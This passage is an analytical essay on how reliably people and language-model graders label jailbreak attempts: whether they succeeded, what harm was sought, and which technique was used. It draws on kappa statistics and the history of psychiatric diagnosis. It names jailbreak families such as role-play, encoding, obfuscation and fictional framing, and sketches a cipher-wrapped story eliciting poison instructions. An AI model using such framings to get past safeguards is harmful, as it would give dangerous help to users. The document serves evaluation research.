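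The study's reliability table gives an overall alpha of 0.533, an AC2 of 0.874 and raw agreement of 65.7%. (The main text gives AC2 as 0.974, which is probably a misprint, since the table's figures for text-only prompts and prompts with images are both close to 0.87.)

Alpha and AC2 cannot both be corrections of the same 65.7% agreement, because a correction for chance can only lower an imperfect agreement figure, and AC2 is well above 65.7%. AC2 is higher because Ford and colleagues calculated it with quadratic weights, which on a five-point scale treat a 1 and a 2 as 94% agreement, and a 1 and a 3 as 75%. They do not state a weighting for the 65.7%, which is presumably the share of exact matches.

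Alpha also gives partial credit, but its version for ordered labels bases the distance between two ratings on how often the raters used those ratings and any between them. About three quarters of the ratings in this study were 1, so a 1 against a 2 counts as a fairly large disagreement in alpha and a tiny one in AC2. Ford and colleagues count an attack as successful if its answer is rated above 1, so the choice between 1 and 2 decides whether an attack worked, yet AC2 gives that disagreement almost no weight.

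Ford and colleagues attribute the low alpha to the large number of harmless answers, and their results for individual models partly support this. Raters agreed on 77.5% of ratings for GPT-5, which gave mostly harmless answers, but alpha was only 0.304. For Qwen Omni, which gave harmful answers more often, raters agreed on only 49.6%, but alpha was higher, at 0.596.

The overall alpha of 0.533 is lower than both the English panel's (0.785) and the Spanish panel's (0.670), and rarity does not easily explain the gap. The two panels rated different texts, because each model answered separately in each language. If the overall calculation treated an English answer and its Spanish counterpart as one case, some of the apparent disagreement between raters would be a real difference between answers. The separate figures for each panel are easier to interpret.

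### What counts as good agreement

Researchers often translate kappa into words using a scale from Landis and Koch (1977), in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*. The University of York's *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* prints it beside a version that the statistician Douglas Altman adapted in 1991:

| Kappa | Landis and Koch | Altman |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.80 | Almost perfect | Very good |
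| Above 0.60, up to 0.80 | Substantial | Good |
| Above 0.40, up to 0.60 | Moderate | Moderate |
| Above 0.20, up to 0.40 | Fair | Fair |
| From 0 to 0.20 | Slight | Poor |
| Negative | Poor | (none) |

Landis and Koch called these bands "clearly arbitrary" and offered them as benchmarks for discussing one example. How much agreement is enough depends on what people will do with the labels. Psychiatrists, for example, have argued over how low a kappa to accept for a diagnosis. A kappa of 0.60 may be enough for a rough count of techniques in a forum, but it is a weak basis for telling an auditor that a test covered every type.

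The Landis and Koch labels are even less informative when people apply them to coefficients other than kappa. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability* reports both measures for diagnoses of schizoid personality disorder. For one pair of raters, the same set of diagnoses gave a kappa of 0.565 ("moderate") and an AC1 of 0.757 ("substantial"). Geijer and colleagues advise against using these bands for AC1.

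### What a single coefficient hides

A single kappa value doesn't show which categories coders confuse, as an example from Landis and Koch illustrates. Two neurologists, one from Winnipeg and one from New Orleans, sorted patients' records into certain, probable, possible, and doubtful or no multiple sclerosis. For the 69 New Orleans patients, kappa was only 0.297. Landis and Koch then recalculated it, counting some near misses as agreement. Accepting "certain" against "probable" raised kappa to 0.332, and also accepting "possible" against "doubtful" raised it to 0.386. When they accepted "probable" against "possible" as well, kappa rose to 0.789. The neurologists mostly needed a clearer boundary between probable and possible disease.

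The same calculation would be useful for a tree of attack types. Suppose two coders disagree on the leaf for 60 of 200 prompts. If their leaves are always in the same family, such as character edits and local rewording, they agree completely about families. If one coder chooses role-play and the other encoding all 60 times, they agree on the family for only 70% of prompts. Kappa for the leaves could be about the same in both cases, but only in the second would a developer choose a different kind of defence depending on which coder's labels they used. Researchers can show the difference by publishing the full table of which labels the coders confused.

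That table also shows whether one coder uses a particular label more often than the other. The Winnipeg neurologist classed 84 of the 149 Winnipeg patients as certain cases, while the New Orleans neurologist classed only 44 of the same patients that way. Kappa is a poor guide to this bias. Suppose that all 40 disagreements in the balanced role-play sample were prompts that coder A called role-play and coder B did not. Coder A would then use the label on 60% of prompts and coder B on 40%, chance agreement would fall to 0.48, and kappa would rise slightly, from 0.60 to 0.62. Yet the coders would be using different definitions of role-play, which a boundary rule in the codebook might fix.

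If both coders have the same bias, such as filing every prompt that contains a cipher under encoding, even the full table will not show it.

### Language models as coders

Shared bias is a particular concern when the coders are language models. Using several models is cheap, but the more often they make the same mistakes, the weaker their agreement is as evidence that a label is correct, even if the models come from different companies.

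Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on judging how two sentences are logically related. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. Kohli measured the correlation between the models' errors, which is 0 if one model's mistakes reveal nothing about another's and 1 if both always fail on the same items. The average was 0.391. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

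n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Here k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation. For nine judges this gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise the result above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6.

Unanimous answers were also weaker evidence than they appeared. When all nine models gave the same answer, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges of the same accuracy. The answer key was a majority vote, so some of these errors may have been defensible minority readings of ambiguous sentences. But Kohli also found that the models amounted to about two independent judges on a separate task with fixed answers. Kohli estimated that human panels were roughly twice as independent, but did so by sampling pooled answers and treating the people as interchangeable.

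Choosing models from different companies does not make their errors independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better of two responses. Three leading models from different companies (GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5) were right about 92% of the time on one test, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Ten judges built from five smaller models were equivalent to about 3.5, although they were much less accurate. Adding the smaller models to a panel of six leading ones made the panel more independent. The three leading models alone still had the most accurate majority vote on that test, but the mixed panel's vote was more accurate on another test, where the three were right only 71% of the time.

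Neither paper asked models to classify jailbreaks, so the correlation for that task could be higher or lower. Models may well label jailbreaks in similar ways, since they have probably learned from many of the same articles about jailbreaking. If three models all label the novel in cipher as role-play, the codebook may be clear, or the models may have learned the same association between fiction and role-play. Running one model three times would be even weaker evidence of a clear codebook, because it shows only whether that model's labels are consistent.

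Human coders can share biases too, especially if the codebook's author trained them or they discussed the cases before labelling them. Kohli and Hossain could measure shared errors because they had answer keys, but for composite attacks, researchers would first have to agree on an answer key.

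## How consistently jailbreaks and misuse cases have been labelled

Suppose a model answers the novel in cipher with a story that contains working instructions for a poison. A coder can judge whether the attack succeeded, mostly from the model's response; what harm the user wanted help with, from the underlying request; and which technique the user relied on, from the way the user built the prompt. Two coders may agree that the attack worked and that it was about poison, but disagree about whether the technique was role-play or encoding.

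Papers often report agreement on "labels" but say little about which of these questions the labellers were answering. Most published figures measure agreement on whether an attack succeeded, while an attack taxonomy depends on agreement about which technique was used.

### Whether the attack succeeded

In at least five recent projects, more than one person judged the same responses. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *JailMeter* to check the answer key for a new automated judge. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) gives the level of agreement between labellers for an older dataset, JailbreakQR. Maple and colleagues ran a similar check for version 1.0 of the MLCommons benchmark. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) and *The Missing Compliance Class* (Bin Safi, 2026) also report such checks.

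| Source | Responses that several people labelled | People per response | Possible labels | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | 100 of 330 | 3 | Complete answer or not | Fleiss' kappa 0.86 |
| Mu, on JailbreakQR | All 400 | 3 | Failed, partly successful, successful | Krippendorff's alpha 0.823 |
| Maple and colleagues | 40 of 859 | 9 | Unsafe or not | 0.88 (coefficient not named) |
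| *AI Security Leaderboard* | A fifth of the sample | 2 | Jailbroken or not | Cohen's kappa 0.80 |
| Bin Safi | 40 from one model, 38 from another | 2 | Six kinds of response | Kappa 0.798 and 0.704 |

These are good figures, and the first is better than it looks because the easiest cases were excluded. Huang and colleagues applied 11 published attacks to 60 harmful questions, sent the resulting 660 prompts to GPT-4o mini, and discarded every response that contained a stock refusal phrase. By Mu's count, 73 of the 330 responses they labelled were successes. If the 100 responses in the agreement check had the same proportion of successes, a kappa of 0.86 means the three annotators were unanimous on about 93 and split two to one on about 7.

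JailbreakQR kept its refusals, which makes it easier to label consistently, but it also has a middle category, "partly successful". Its alpha of 0.823 treats near misses between annotators as partial agreement. Mu counts partial successes as successes when computing success rates, so whether an attack counts as successful depends on the boundary between "failed" and "partly successful". A single alpha for all three labels doesn't show how well the annotators agreed on that boundary.

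In the MLCommons check, the nine reviewers agreed much more on whether a response was unsafe than on the two ratings used to reach that verdict. Agreement was only 0.54 on how far the response treated the harm as acceptable and 0.63 on how much practical help it gave. The verdict can be more reliable than the ratings because, for most hazards, a response is unsafe if either rating reaches the top of its scale. Two reviewers can therefore both call a response unsafe when one gives the top rating only for treating the harm as acceptable and the other only for practical help.

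A single person then labelled the other 819 responses. Maple and colleagues used the full set of labels as the answer key for their automated evaluator, which marked 16.4% of unsafe responses as safe and 37.9% of safe responses as unsafe. Because one person supplied most of the labels, some of these apparent errors may be that person's mistakes. Maple and colleagues accept that weaknesses in the labels limit how accurate any evaluator can appear.

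Nobody can use these published error rates to correct the benchmark's published results, because the two are inconsistent. An evaluator that flags 37.9% of safe responses and catches most unsafe ones should flag at least 37.9% of any model's responses, even if all of them are safe. The benchmark reported an unsafe rate of 18.65% under attack. The evaluator's error rates must therefore have been different on the benchmark's own responses, probably with far fewer false alarms. That is plausible, because the answer key came from only 15 harmful requests and the benchmark used 264.

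*AI Security Leaderboard* shows that error rates can also vary by subject. Its automated evaluators matched the human labels on 89.0% of 600 responses, but they missed 33% of the real jailbreaks in biology, compared with 11.4% in cybersecurity. Reviewers who were not shown the earlier labels then re-examined every response on which the evaluators and the human labels disagreed. This is a sensible way to catch mistakes made by one side, but it cannot catch responses that both sides mislabelled in the same way.

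### Reliable labels for different definitions

High agreement within a project shows that its annotators could apply its definition of success, but other projects may define success differently. Huang and colleagues ran eight existing evaluation methods on their 330 responses, 73 of which their annotators had labelled as successes. The method from the JailbreakRadar benchmark found 72 of those 73, but it counted about 305 responses as successes in total, a figure worked out from its published precision. The success rate is therefore 22% by the annotators' labels and about 92% by JailbreakRadar's.

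Most of this gap probably comes from the definitions. Huang and colleagues count only a complete answer to the original question. As Mu describes it, JailbreakRadar accepts a relevant response that adds some content and either provides some of the requested information or expresses willingness to do so. A response that agrees to help but offers only generalities fails Huang and colleagues' definition and may meet JailbreakRadar's. Two careful people using different definitions could therefore disagree about such a response every time.

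The same scoring instructions can give different results when different models apply them. The StrongREJECT method scores a response on whether it refuses, and then on how convincing and specific it is. When Huang and colleagues applied it using GPT-4o mini, the results matched the human labels on 80.9% of responses but identified only about a quarter of the successful jailbreaks. Mu applied it to the same dataset using a version of Qwen3.8-27B, and the results matched the human labels on 93.0% of responses.

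JailMeter has the same weakness. It matched 97.3% of the human labels when it ran on GPT-4o mini, but with a small Qwen model it found only 5 of the 73 successes. In Mu's test, with the larger Qwen model, at least three other methods did better than JailMeter on Huang and colleagues' dataset. A paper that names StrongREJECT or JailMeter but not the model it ran on therefore omits a detail that could change the reported success rate considerably.

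### Graders that miss a whole class of response

Huang and colleagues' comparison also includes a method from a paper on the I-FSJ attack. It agreed with the human labels on 77.9% of responses but identified none of the successful attacks. Failures also made up 77.9% of the dataset, so the method must have labelled every response a failure.

Bin Safi found that popular small models can perform almost as badly when researchers use them as graders. Bin Safi combined 100 harmful requests with nine families of attack and sent the resulting 900 prompts to each of two models. Eight graders then classified each response as refusal, evasion, compliance or gibberish. Bin Safi compared the other graders with Gemini 2.5 Flash as a common reference point, without assuming its labels were correct.

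The grader Llama 3.1 8B agreed with the reference on 78.0% of the responses from Gemma 3 12B. Its kappa was 0.451, which is "moderate" on Landis and Koch's scale. Yet it labelled no responses as compliance, so anyone who relied on it would have reported that no attack worked. Of the 128 responses that the reference labelled as compliance, Llama 3.1 8B labelled 96 as evasions and 32 as refusals.

The overall agreement looked respectable because refusals were common. Refusals made up 71.6% of the reference labels, so a grader that always answered "refusal" would have scored 71.6%. Kappa corrects for some of this, but a kappa of 0.451 still doesn't show that a whole class is missing.

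Which class goes missing also depends on the technique. The grading instructions defined evasion partly as a retreat into fiction or general education without harmful detail, but several attacks ask for harmful detail in those same forms. The small graders seem to have labelled these responses by their form. For the other target model, Qwen 2.5 7B, the reference labels included 26 cases in which fictional framing had produced compliance. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B labelled none of them as compliance, while gpt-oss-20b labelled all 26 that way.

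This is the clearest reason to keep the three questions separate. A researcher who used one of the small graders would report that fictional framing hardly ever works. That conclusion would be wrong because of errors in the success labels, even if every technique label were correct.

Bin Safi recommends publishing how many responses each grader put in each class, which takes no extra work. Someone who saw zero compliant responses beside 180 evasions would have reason to read the evasions. The model may really have resisted every attack, so comparing the counts with a second grader's would help show whether the first grader was faulty.

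The human labels in the same study suggest that even the reference grader was too lenient towards the target models. After weighting to match the full sets of responses, people found compliance in 27.1% of one set and 28.2% of the other, while the reference grader found it in 16.5% and 14.9% of the same responses. People agreed with less than half of the reference grader's evasion labels. The samples were small, but both sets show the same pattern, and the difficult distinction is between evading a request and fulfilling it.

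Bin Safi also gives an example of a written rule improving agreement. Some responses turned the request around, such as by explaining how to protect card data when the user had asked how to steal it. Graders disagreed about whether this was a refusal or an evasion. A ruling that it was an evasion raised agreement among three graders on contested responses from 49% to 74%. Bin Safi made the ruling after labelling had begun, so agreement on fresh responses might rise by less. The ruling also raised the share of responses that one grader labelled as non-refusals by 8.9 percentage points, so a laboratory that counts every non-refusal as a success would report a higher success rate because of the ruling alone.

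### What harm the attacker wanted

There is much less evidence on the second question, and most of the useful evidence comes from one study. Hossain, Ahad and colleagues (2026; separate from Hossain, Yousefi and Lim's study of correlated judges) sorted harmful requests into 14 categories, such as malware, phishing and keylogging. They call these attack categories, but they describe what the attacker wants, so they are closer to what MLCommons calls hazards.

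Six small language models labelled each plain request, and the researchers used the most common label. They then rewrote the requests with hundreds of jailbreak strategies and gave each rewritten prompt its original request's label. To check the labels, two human experts independently categorised 300 prompts. At least five of the six models had agreed on the label for half of these prompts, and only three had agreed for the other half.

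The experts chose the same category for 72.6% of the prompts, but this average conceals enormous differences:

| Category | Experts agreed with each other | Models' label matched, where the experts agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Keylogging | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| USB-based attack | 97.2% | 0.0% |
| Phishing | 70.5% | 100.0% |
| Malware | 55.6% | 88.0% |
| Remote code execution | 36.4% | 25.0% |
| Social engineering | 29.5% | 38.5% |
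| All categories | 72.6% | 71.1% |

The low figures are unsurprising because the categories overlap. Phishing is a kind of social engineering, and an email that tricks an employee into installing a malicious program could reasonably be labelled phishing, social engineering or malware. Keylogging is a much narrower category. The experts may have understood every prompt the same way and differed only about which of several accurate labels to record.

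The second expert accepted the models' phishing label for every prompt, while the first accepted it for only 70.5%, so the experts agreed with each other on 70.5% of the prompts. The first expert was evidently using a narrower definition of phishing or giving priority to another category. A rule about which label takes precedence might remove much of this disagreement.

In the USB row, the experts almost always agreed with each other, but the models' label never matched theirs. The models also agreed with each other in this category, at a level the paper's measure counts as "substantial". Perhaps they chose the label whenever a request mentioned a USB stick, while the experts looked at what the software on the stick would do. Whatever the cause, agreement among the models did not show that people would accept their label.

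Hossain and colleagues conclude, more favourably, that unanimous agreement among the models is a reliable stand-in for expert judgment, and cite the figure of 71.1%. But that figure covers the prompts on which the two people agreed. To support their conclusion, they would need the match rate for prompts on which all six models agreed. The 72.6% doesn't estimate how often experts would agree across the whole dataset, because the researchers chose equal numbers of easy and hard prompts. They also report it without correcting for chance.

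The paper reports a very low kappa for the six models, 0.053. Hossain and colleagues first replaced each label with a note of whether it matched the majority label for that prompt, and then calculated kappa from these notes. The figure is therefore not an ordinary Fleiss' kappa, which would measure reliability by comparing the categories that the models chose.

Suppose, for example, that six models label a set of prompts. On every prompt, five choose the same category and the sixth chooses another, and overall the models use ten categories equally often. On each prompt, 10 of the 15 possible pairs of models agree, so observed agreement is 0.67. Chance agreement among ten equally common categories is 0.10, which gives a kappa of 0.63.

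Replacing the labels with "agrees with the majority" and "disagrees" leaves observed agreement at 0.67. But five-sixths of the new labels are "agrees", so chance agreement rises to 0.72 and kappa falls to −0.20, even though the models' choices are the same.

The second calculation mostly measures whether dissent is concentrated on particular prompts. The result is high if the models dissent together on a few difficult prompts and nowhere else, but negative if each prompt has one dissenter, even if the categories are sensible. The method also counts two dissenters as agreeing even when they chose different categories. A value of 0.053 therefore doesn't mean the models barely agreed on what the attacker wanted.

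The same caution applies to the kappas for individual categories, which range from 0.37 for malware to 0.80 for backdoors and password cracking. Hossain and colleagues take these as evidence that narrow technical categories are more reliable than broad ones. The experts' raw agreement supports that reading better than the kappas do, although remote code execution, a technical category, scored low. Some kappas are also very uncertain. For data exfiltration, the 95% confidence interval runs from about zero to 0.80.

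### Which technique the attacker used

Almost no published work measures how well people agree when they label jailbreaks by technique. *Guarding the Guardrails* collected 1,364 conversations from 48 students, who each spent two hours attacking an Italian language model. The researchers labelled every conversation by hand with their own taxonomy, but they report no coefficient for agreement between human coders.

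These labels would have been a demanding test for a second coder, who would have had to notice the same techniques as the first coder in each conversation. Excluding conversations with no technique or with a ready-made automatic trigger, about 1,200 conversations carry nearly 2,300 family labels, or 1.9 each. This is better evidence than the earlier literature offered that people combine techniques when they attack a model freely, although the conversations contain about three attacking messages on average, so some of the combined techniques may have appeared in separate messages. The taxonomy's categories also overlap. For example, it classifies hiding instructions inside code or data as obfuscation, but describes it as often involving cognitive overload as well.

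Small differences in coding could change the study's ranking of techniques. Obfuscation had the lowest success rate of the seven families, at 9.4% (13 of 139 conversations). Privilege escalation, in which the user claims special authority, was next lowest at 11.0%. If a second coder had found obfuscation in three more successful conversations, its rate would have been 11.3%, and privilege escalation would have ranked lowest. Without a measure of agreement between coders, readers can't tell whether another coder would have produced the same ranking.

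The study does compare its human labels with GPT-5's for the techniques used in 91 successful attacks. GPT-5 reproduced 22% of the family labels that the researchers had assigned, or 26% when its instructions included the taxonomy. At the taxonomy's second level, the figures were 14% and 20%.

These figures are low, but they don't quite measure reliability. The researchers labelled the techniques in each conversation, whereas they asked GPT-5 only for those that were succeeding and likely to make the model comply in its next reply. GPT-5 could therefore have detected a role-play, rated it ineffective and left it out. When GPT-5 worked without the taxonomy, the researchers also had to translate its free-text answers into their categories. And since the reliability of the human labels is unknown, a mismatch could be an error by either GPT-5 or the researchers.

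The taxonomy helped more with the simpler task of detecting whether the user was attempting a jailbreak. GPT-5's success rate rose from 65.9% to 78.0% when its instructions included the taxonomy. A set of categories may therefore help a model recognise attacks that it cannot classify consistently. However, all 91 conversations were successful attacks, so the test could not show whether the taxonomy simply made GPT-5 more likely to label any conversation a jailbreak attempt.

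The 0.88 agreement reported for version 1.0 of the MLCommons benchmark can't be used to confirm what Maple and colleagues expect, that exclusive categories improve agreement, because the nine reviewers judged only whether responses were unsafe. Reviewers could agree perfectly about that without being able to tell a wrapper from a role-play.

Evidence is scarce partly because benchmark builders rarely need anyone to identify a technique. Bin Safi knew which of the nine attack families had produced each prompt, and Huang and colleagues knew which of their 11 methods they had applied. They could label each prompt correctly from the record of how it was made, but analysts of real attacks have no such record.

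Research teams differ on which type a published method belongs to. Huang and colleagues list AutoDAN as an optimization-based attack and GPTFuzzer as a generation-based one. *Guarding the Guardrails* puts both under genetic algorithms, because each evolves a population of candidate prompts. The two papers use different schemes, so their disagreement doesn't show that either scheme is unreliable. Measuring reliability would require a test that is missing, in which several people apply one scheme to the same prompts.

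### Incidents and system failures

Records of real incidents raise the same three questions but give coders less information. A news story about an AI-assisted fraud usually describes the victim and the loss but seldom prints the prompt. Coders may therefore agree easily on the harm but have to guess the technique. A single agreement figure for all fields in an incident database would hide this difference, much as the average of 72.6% hides the difference between keylogging and social engineering.

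Researchers who study failures without an attacker have gone further in testing their categories. MAST, a taxonomy of how teams of AI agents fail at their tasks, has a reported kappa of 0.88. Three annotators labelled a few transcripts, resolved their disagreements and revised the definitions, then repeated the process on new transcripts. Because the transcripts were new, the annotators could not simply repeat labels they had already agreed on. But they had shaped the definitions themselves and knew how the others read them, so newcomers with only the written codebook would probably agree less.

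## How psychiatry made diagnosis more reliable

Since at least the 1950s, psychiatrists have tested the reliability of diagnosis by having several clinicians independently diagnose the same patients, a kind of test that jailbreak researchers lack. Early agreement was poor, so psychiatrists wrote explicit criteria for each disorder. It is hard to say how much the criteria helped, because researchers kept changing how they measured agreement.

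### New York and London

American hospitals used to record far more schizophrenia than British hospitals, which recorded more affective disorders (mainly depression and mania). To find out whether the patients or the psychiatrists differed, the US–UK Diagnostic Project had its own staff diagnose patients in New York and London by a single method, and most of the difference between the cities disappeared. The researchers also showed the same recorded interviews to psychiatrists in both countries, and the Americans diagnosed schizophrenia much more often.

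In *Reliability of psychiatric diagnoses in the 21st century*, Boberg, Henriksen and colleagues (2026) place the project among studies that found low agreement. The project also exposed a problem that a study in one city would have missed, because psychiatrists in New York could have agreed very well with each other while using a broader idea of schizophrenia than psychiatrists in London.

In 1974 the psychiatrist Robert Spitzer and the statistician Joseph Fleiss reanalysed earlier reliability studies using kappa. They found kappas of 0.57 for schizophrenia, 0.45 for anxiety and 0.41 for affective disorders. They considered only values above 0.7 satisfactory, and concluded that the reliability of psychiatric diagnosis "is not good".

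Erwin Stengel had already recommended more explicit definitions as a remedy in 1959, and in 1972 John Feighner and colleagues published diagnostic criteria for research. Spitzer and colleagues followed with the Research Diagnostic Criteria in 1978. The aim was to let researchers in different places study similar patients.

Early tests of criteria combined with structured interviews, in which the clinician works through prepared questions, gave mixed results. In 1977 Helzer and colleagues reported kappas of 0.82 for mania, 0.76 for anxiety, 0.58 for schizophrenia and 0.55 for depression. The kappa for schizophrenia was almost the same as before the criteria existed.

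### How explicit criteria work

Spitzer led the work on DSM-III, the 1980 edition of the manual, which brought explicit criteria into ordinary practice. Earlier editions gave a short description of each disorder, and the psychiatrist judged how well the patient matched it. Explicit criteria divide that judgment into narrower questions and give a rule for combining the answers.

For example, DSM-5, the 2013 edition, uses a list of 11 symptoms to diagnose alcohol use disorder (Regier, Narrow and colleagues, 2013, *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II*). The disorder is mild if a patient has two or three symptoms, moderate with four or five, and severe with six or more. The clinician only has to decide whether each symptom is present, not whether the patient is "an alcoholic".

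Patients can meet such a rule with any of 2,036 combinations of two or more symptoms from a list of 11. Two patients with the mild form may have no symptom in common, and two with the severe form may share only one.

The rule also makes some patients much harder to agree on than others. If one clinician counts eight symptoms and another counts seven, both diagnose the severe form, but if one counts two and the other counts one, only the first makes a diagnosis. Agreement therefore depends on how many patients are near a threshold, as well as how clearly the criteria are written.

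Criteria can also include exclusions, which determine the diagnosis when a patient meets the definitions of two disorders. In DSM-III's strict hierarchy, schizophrenia, major depression and autism outranked conditions such as generalized anxiety disorder, panic disorder and PTSD (post-traumatic stress disorder). A patient who met the criteria for both major depression and generalized anxiety disorder was diagnosed only with depression. The reasoning was that the more severe illness would account for the milder symptoms.

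An attack taxonomy could likewise rule that encoding always outranks role-play, so that coders would not have to judge which dominates. But the role-play would still go unrecorded. In psychiatry, too, the Epidemiologic Catchment Area study, a large population survey, showed that a strict hierarchy discarded much useful clinical information. The next two editions of the manual removed some of the exclusions, so more patients could receive several diagnoses at once.

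### The DSM-III and DSM-IV trials

Psychiatrists tested DSM-III in field trials, in which ordinary clinicians used the draft criteria on their own patients. About two-thirds of the patients had separate interviews with two clinicians. For the rest, one clinician conducted the interview and both rated the patient. For the separate interviews, the overall kappa for the main psychiatric disorders was 0.66. Boberg and colleagues quote a better-known figure of 0.72 from the manual, which may include patients who had only one interview.

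These numbers were encouraging, but they came from small samples. Many diagnoses had fewer than six patients, and the researchers gave no confidence intervals. Four diagnoses had a perfect kappa of 1.00, each based on three cases or fewer. The clinicians also chose which patients to include, and nobody checked that the two clinicians had reached their diagnoses independently.

The results for broad groups of disorders sometimes differed widely between reports. For affective disorders, the first report in 1979 gave a kappa of 0.59, while the manual gave 0.83 a year later, presumably from a different set of patients.

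Researchers ran the DSM-IV trials in the 1990s mainly to find out how many patients would gain or lose a diagnosis under the new criteria. *Response to Hasin et al. Letter* points out that reliability between separate interviews was not a major focus. When researchers did measure reliability, they often had two clinicians watch the same videotape. They also selected patients from specialist clinics and used highly trained interviewers.

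### The DSM-5 trials

The DSM-5 trials, held mostly in 2011, were far more demanding. *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part I* (Clarke et al., 2013) describes their design. Eleven academic centres took part, seven for adults and four for children. The 279 interviewers were clinicians, including psychiatrists, trainees, psychologists, counsellors, social workers and nurses. They received a one-hour online session and a three-hour class, roughly the training any clinician could expect after the manual came out.

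More than 86% of the 2,246 patients who had a first interview returned for a second with a different clinician, between four hours and two weeks later. The researchers kept this interval short so that few patients would recover or fall ill in between. They chose both clinicians at random from those new to the patient, and neither clinician knew the other's findings or the patient's existing diagnosis. The clinicians interviewed in their usual way and then recorded the symptoms on a computer checklist.

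The researchers also set a target for precision, a standard error below 0.1. The standard error measures how much a kappa would vary if they repeated the trial with new patients. At 0.1, the 95% confidence interval extends about 0.2 on either side of the estimate. (In practice they accepted intervals up to 0.5 wide, which is slightly looser.)

This target is difficult to meet for rare disorders. If a disorder affects 5% of patients, meeting the target takes 28 cases, and a clinic would have to examine 560 patients at random to find them. The researchers therefore sorted patients by their existing diagnoses or symptoms, examined extra patients from the rarer groups, and weighted the results to match each clinic's mix of patients. Even so, of the 60 planned trials, each testing one diagnosis at one centre, only 39 produced a precise enough result.

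Regier and colleagues reported these kappas, among others:

| Diagnosis | Pooled kappa | 95% interval | Kappa at each centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major neurocognitive disorder (dementia) | 0.78 | 0.68 to 0.88 | 0.75, 0.80 |
| Autism spectrum disorder (children) | 0.69 | 0.58 to 0.79 | 0.66, 0.72 |
| PTSD | 0.67 | 0.59 to 0.75 | 0.63, 0.69 |
| Bipolar I disorder | 0.56 | 0.45 to 0.67 | 0.27, 0.73 |
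| Schizophrenia | 0.46 | 0.34 to 0.59 | 0.39, 0.50 |
| Alcohol use disorder | 0.40 | 0.27 to 0.54 | One centre |
| Major depression (adults) | 0.28 | 0.20 to 0.35 | 0.13, 0.25, 0.27, 0.42 |
| Generalized anxiety disorder | 0.20 | 0.02 to 0.36 | One centre |
| Mixed anxiety-depressive disorder (adults) | 0.00 | −0.10 to 0.09 | −0.04, 0.19 |

Some of the pooled figures are far from the result at any single clinic. For mild neurocognitive disorder, a mild loss of mental abilities, kappa was 0.76 at the Mayo Clinic and 0.18 at UCLA, and the pooled value was 0.48. Both clinics used the same written criteria but had different patients and clinicians, and Clarke and colleagues warn that differences between clinicians limit comparisons between centres.

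The kappa used in these trials is the chance that the second clinician gives a diagnosis to patients who received it from the first, minus the chance that the second clinician gives it to other patients. At the Houston centre, the published figures imply that a patient with a first diagnosis of PTSD had an 82% chance of receiving it again, compared with 13% for other patients. For major depression, the chances were 52% and 27%, so a first diagnosis only weakly predicted the second.

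The journal editorial *The Initial Field Trials of DSM-5* tried to explain the schizophrenia result with a different example, a disorder that 10% of patients have and on which two colleagues agree 85% of the time. It gave the kappa as 0.46, but the usual formula gives about 0.17. A kappa of 0.46 would require about 90% agreement, most of it on patients who don't have the disorder.

### Why the figures fell

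Boberg and colleagues collected figures from the main studies, which look like a rise followed by a collapse:

| Diagnosis | Spitzer and Fleiss, 1974 | Helzer and colleagues, 1977 | DSM-III manual, 1980 | DSM-5 trials, 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schizophrenia | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.46 |
| Mania or bipolar I | 0.41 (all affective disorders) | 0.82 | 0.83 (all affective disorders) | 0.56 |
| Depression | Included above | 0.55 | Included above | 0.28 |
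| Anxiety | 0.45 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.20 (generalized anxiety only) |

The criteria for depression were the same as in DSM-IV, so worse criteria cannot explain its low figure. David Kupfer, who chaired the DSM-5 task force, and Helena Kraemer, the trials' chief methodologist, explained in Psychiatric News' *What We Learned From DSM-5 Field Trials* that they had included depression and generalized anxiety partly because the criteria for both were changing very little. The two disorders could therefore serve as a reference for comparing the new trials with the old ones.

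What had changed was the design:

| Trials | Patients | How the second clinician reached a diagnosis | Interview |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSM-III | Ordinary patients whom the clinicians picked | A separate interview for about two-thirds; the same interview for the rest | The clinician's usual one |
| DSM-IV | Selected patients in specialist settings | Often by watching the same videotape | Structured |
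| DSM-5 | Ordinary patients, including those with several disorders | Always a separate interview | The clinician's usual one, then a checklist |

Two clinicians who watch the same interview hear the same questions and answers, so if a patient mentions panic attacks only when asked, either both clinicians hear about them or neither does. In separate interviews, one clinician may ask and the other may not, or the patient may answer differently on another day. A shared interview removes these sources of disagreement, but they remain when real patients see two doctors separately.

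Michael Chmielewski and colleagues measured this effect in *Method Matters* (2015). They diagnosed 339 psychiatric patients using DSM-IV criteria and a structured interview. For 49 patients, a second clinician listened to a recording of the interview, and the average kappa was 0.80. For 218 patients, a second clinician conducted a separate interview, and the average kappa was 0.47. The criteria and the type of interview were the same, so the study design alone could reduce agreement from excellent to mediocre.

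The patients' symptoms had probably not changed much. Their own ratings of their symptoms were stable between the two interviews, and changes in the ratings did not predict changes in diagnosis. This suggests that much of the disagreement came from what the interviewers asked and how they interpreted the answers.

Studying only patients who are easy to diagnose can also raise kappa. In a hypothetical example, two clinicians agree on 95% of clear cases and 60% of borderline ones, and each diagnoses half the patients with a disorder. If researchers include only clear cases, kappa is 0.90. If 40% of the patients are borderline, agreement falls to 81% and kappa to 0.62, even though the clinicians' skill hasn't changed.

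Patients with several disorders also made agreement harder, and the DSM-5 trials did not try to exclude them. At Houston, most of the patients with depression, PTSD, alcohol use disorder or generalized anxiety had more than one of the four. Regier and colleagues describe how this could lower kappa for some disorders and leave it high for others. If one clinician records all four disorders and another decides that PTSD accounts for all the symptoms, they agree about PTSD but disagree about the other three.

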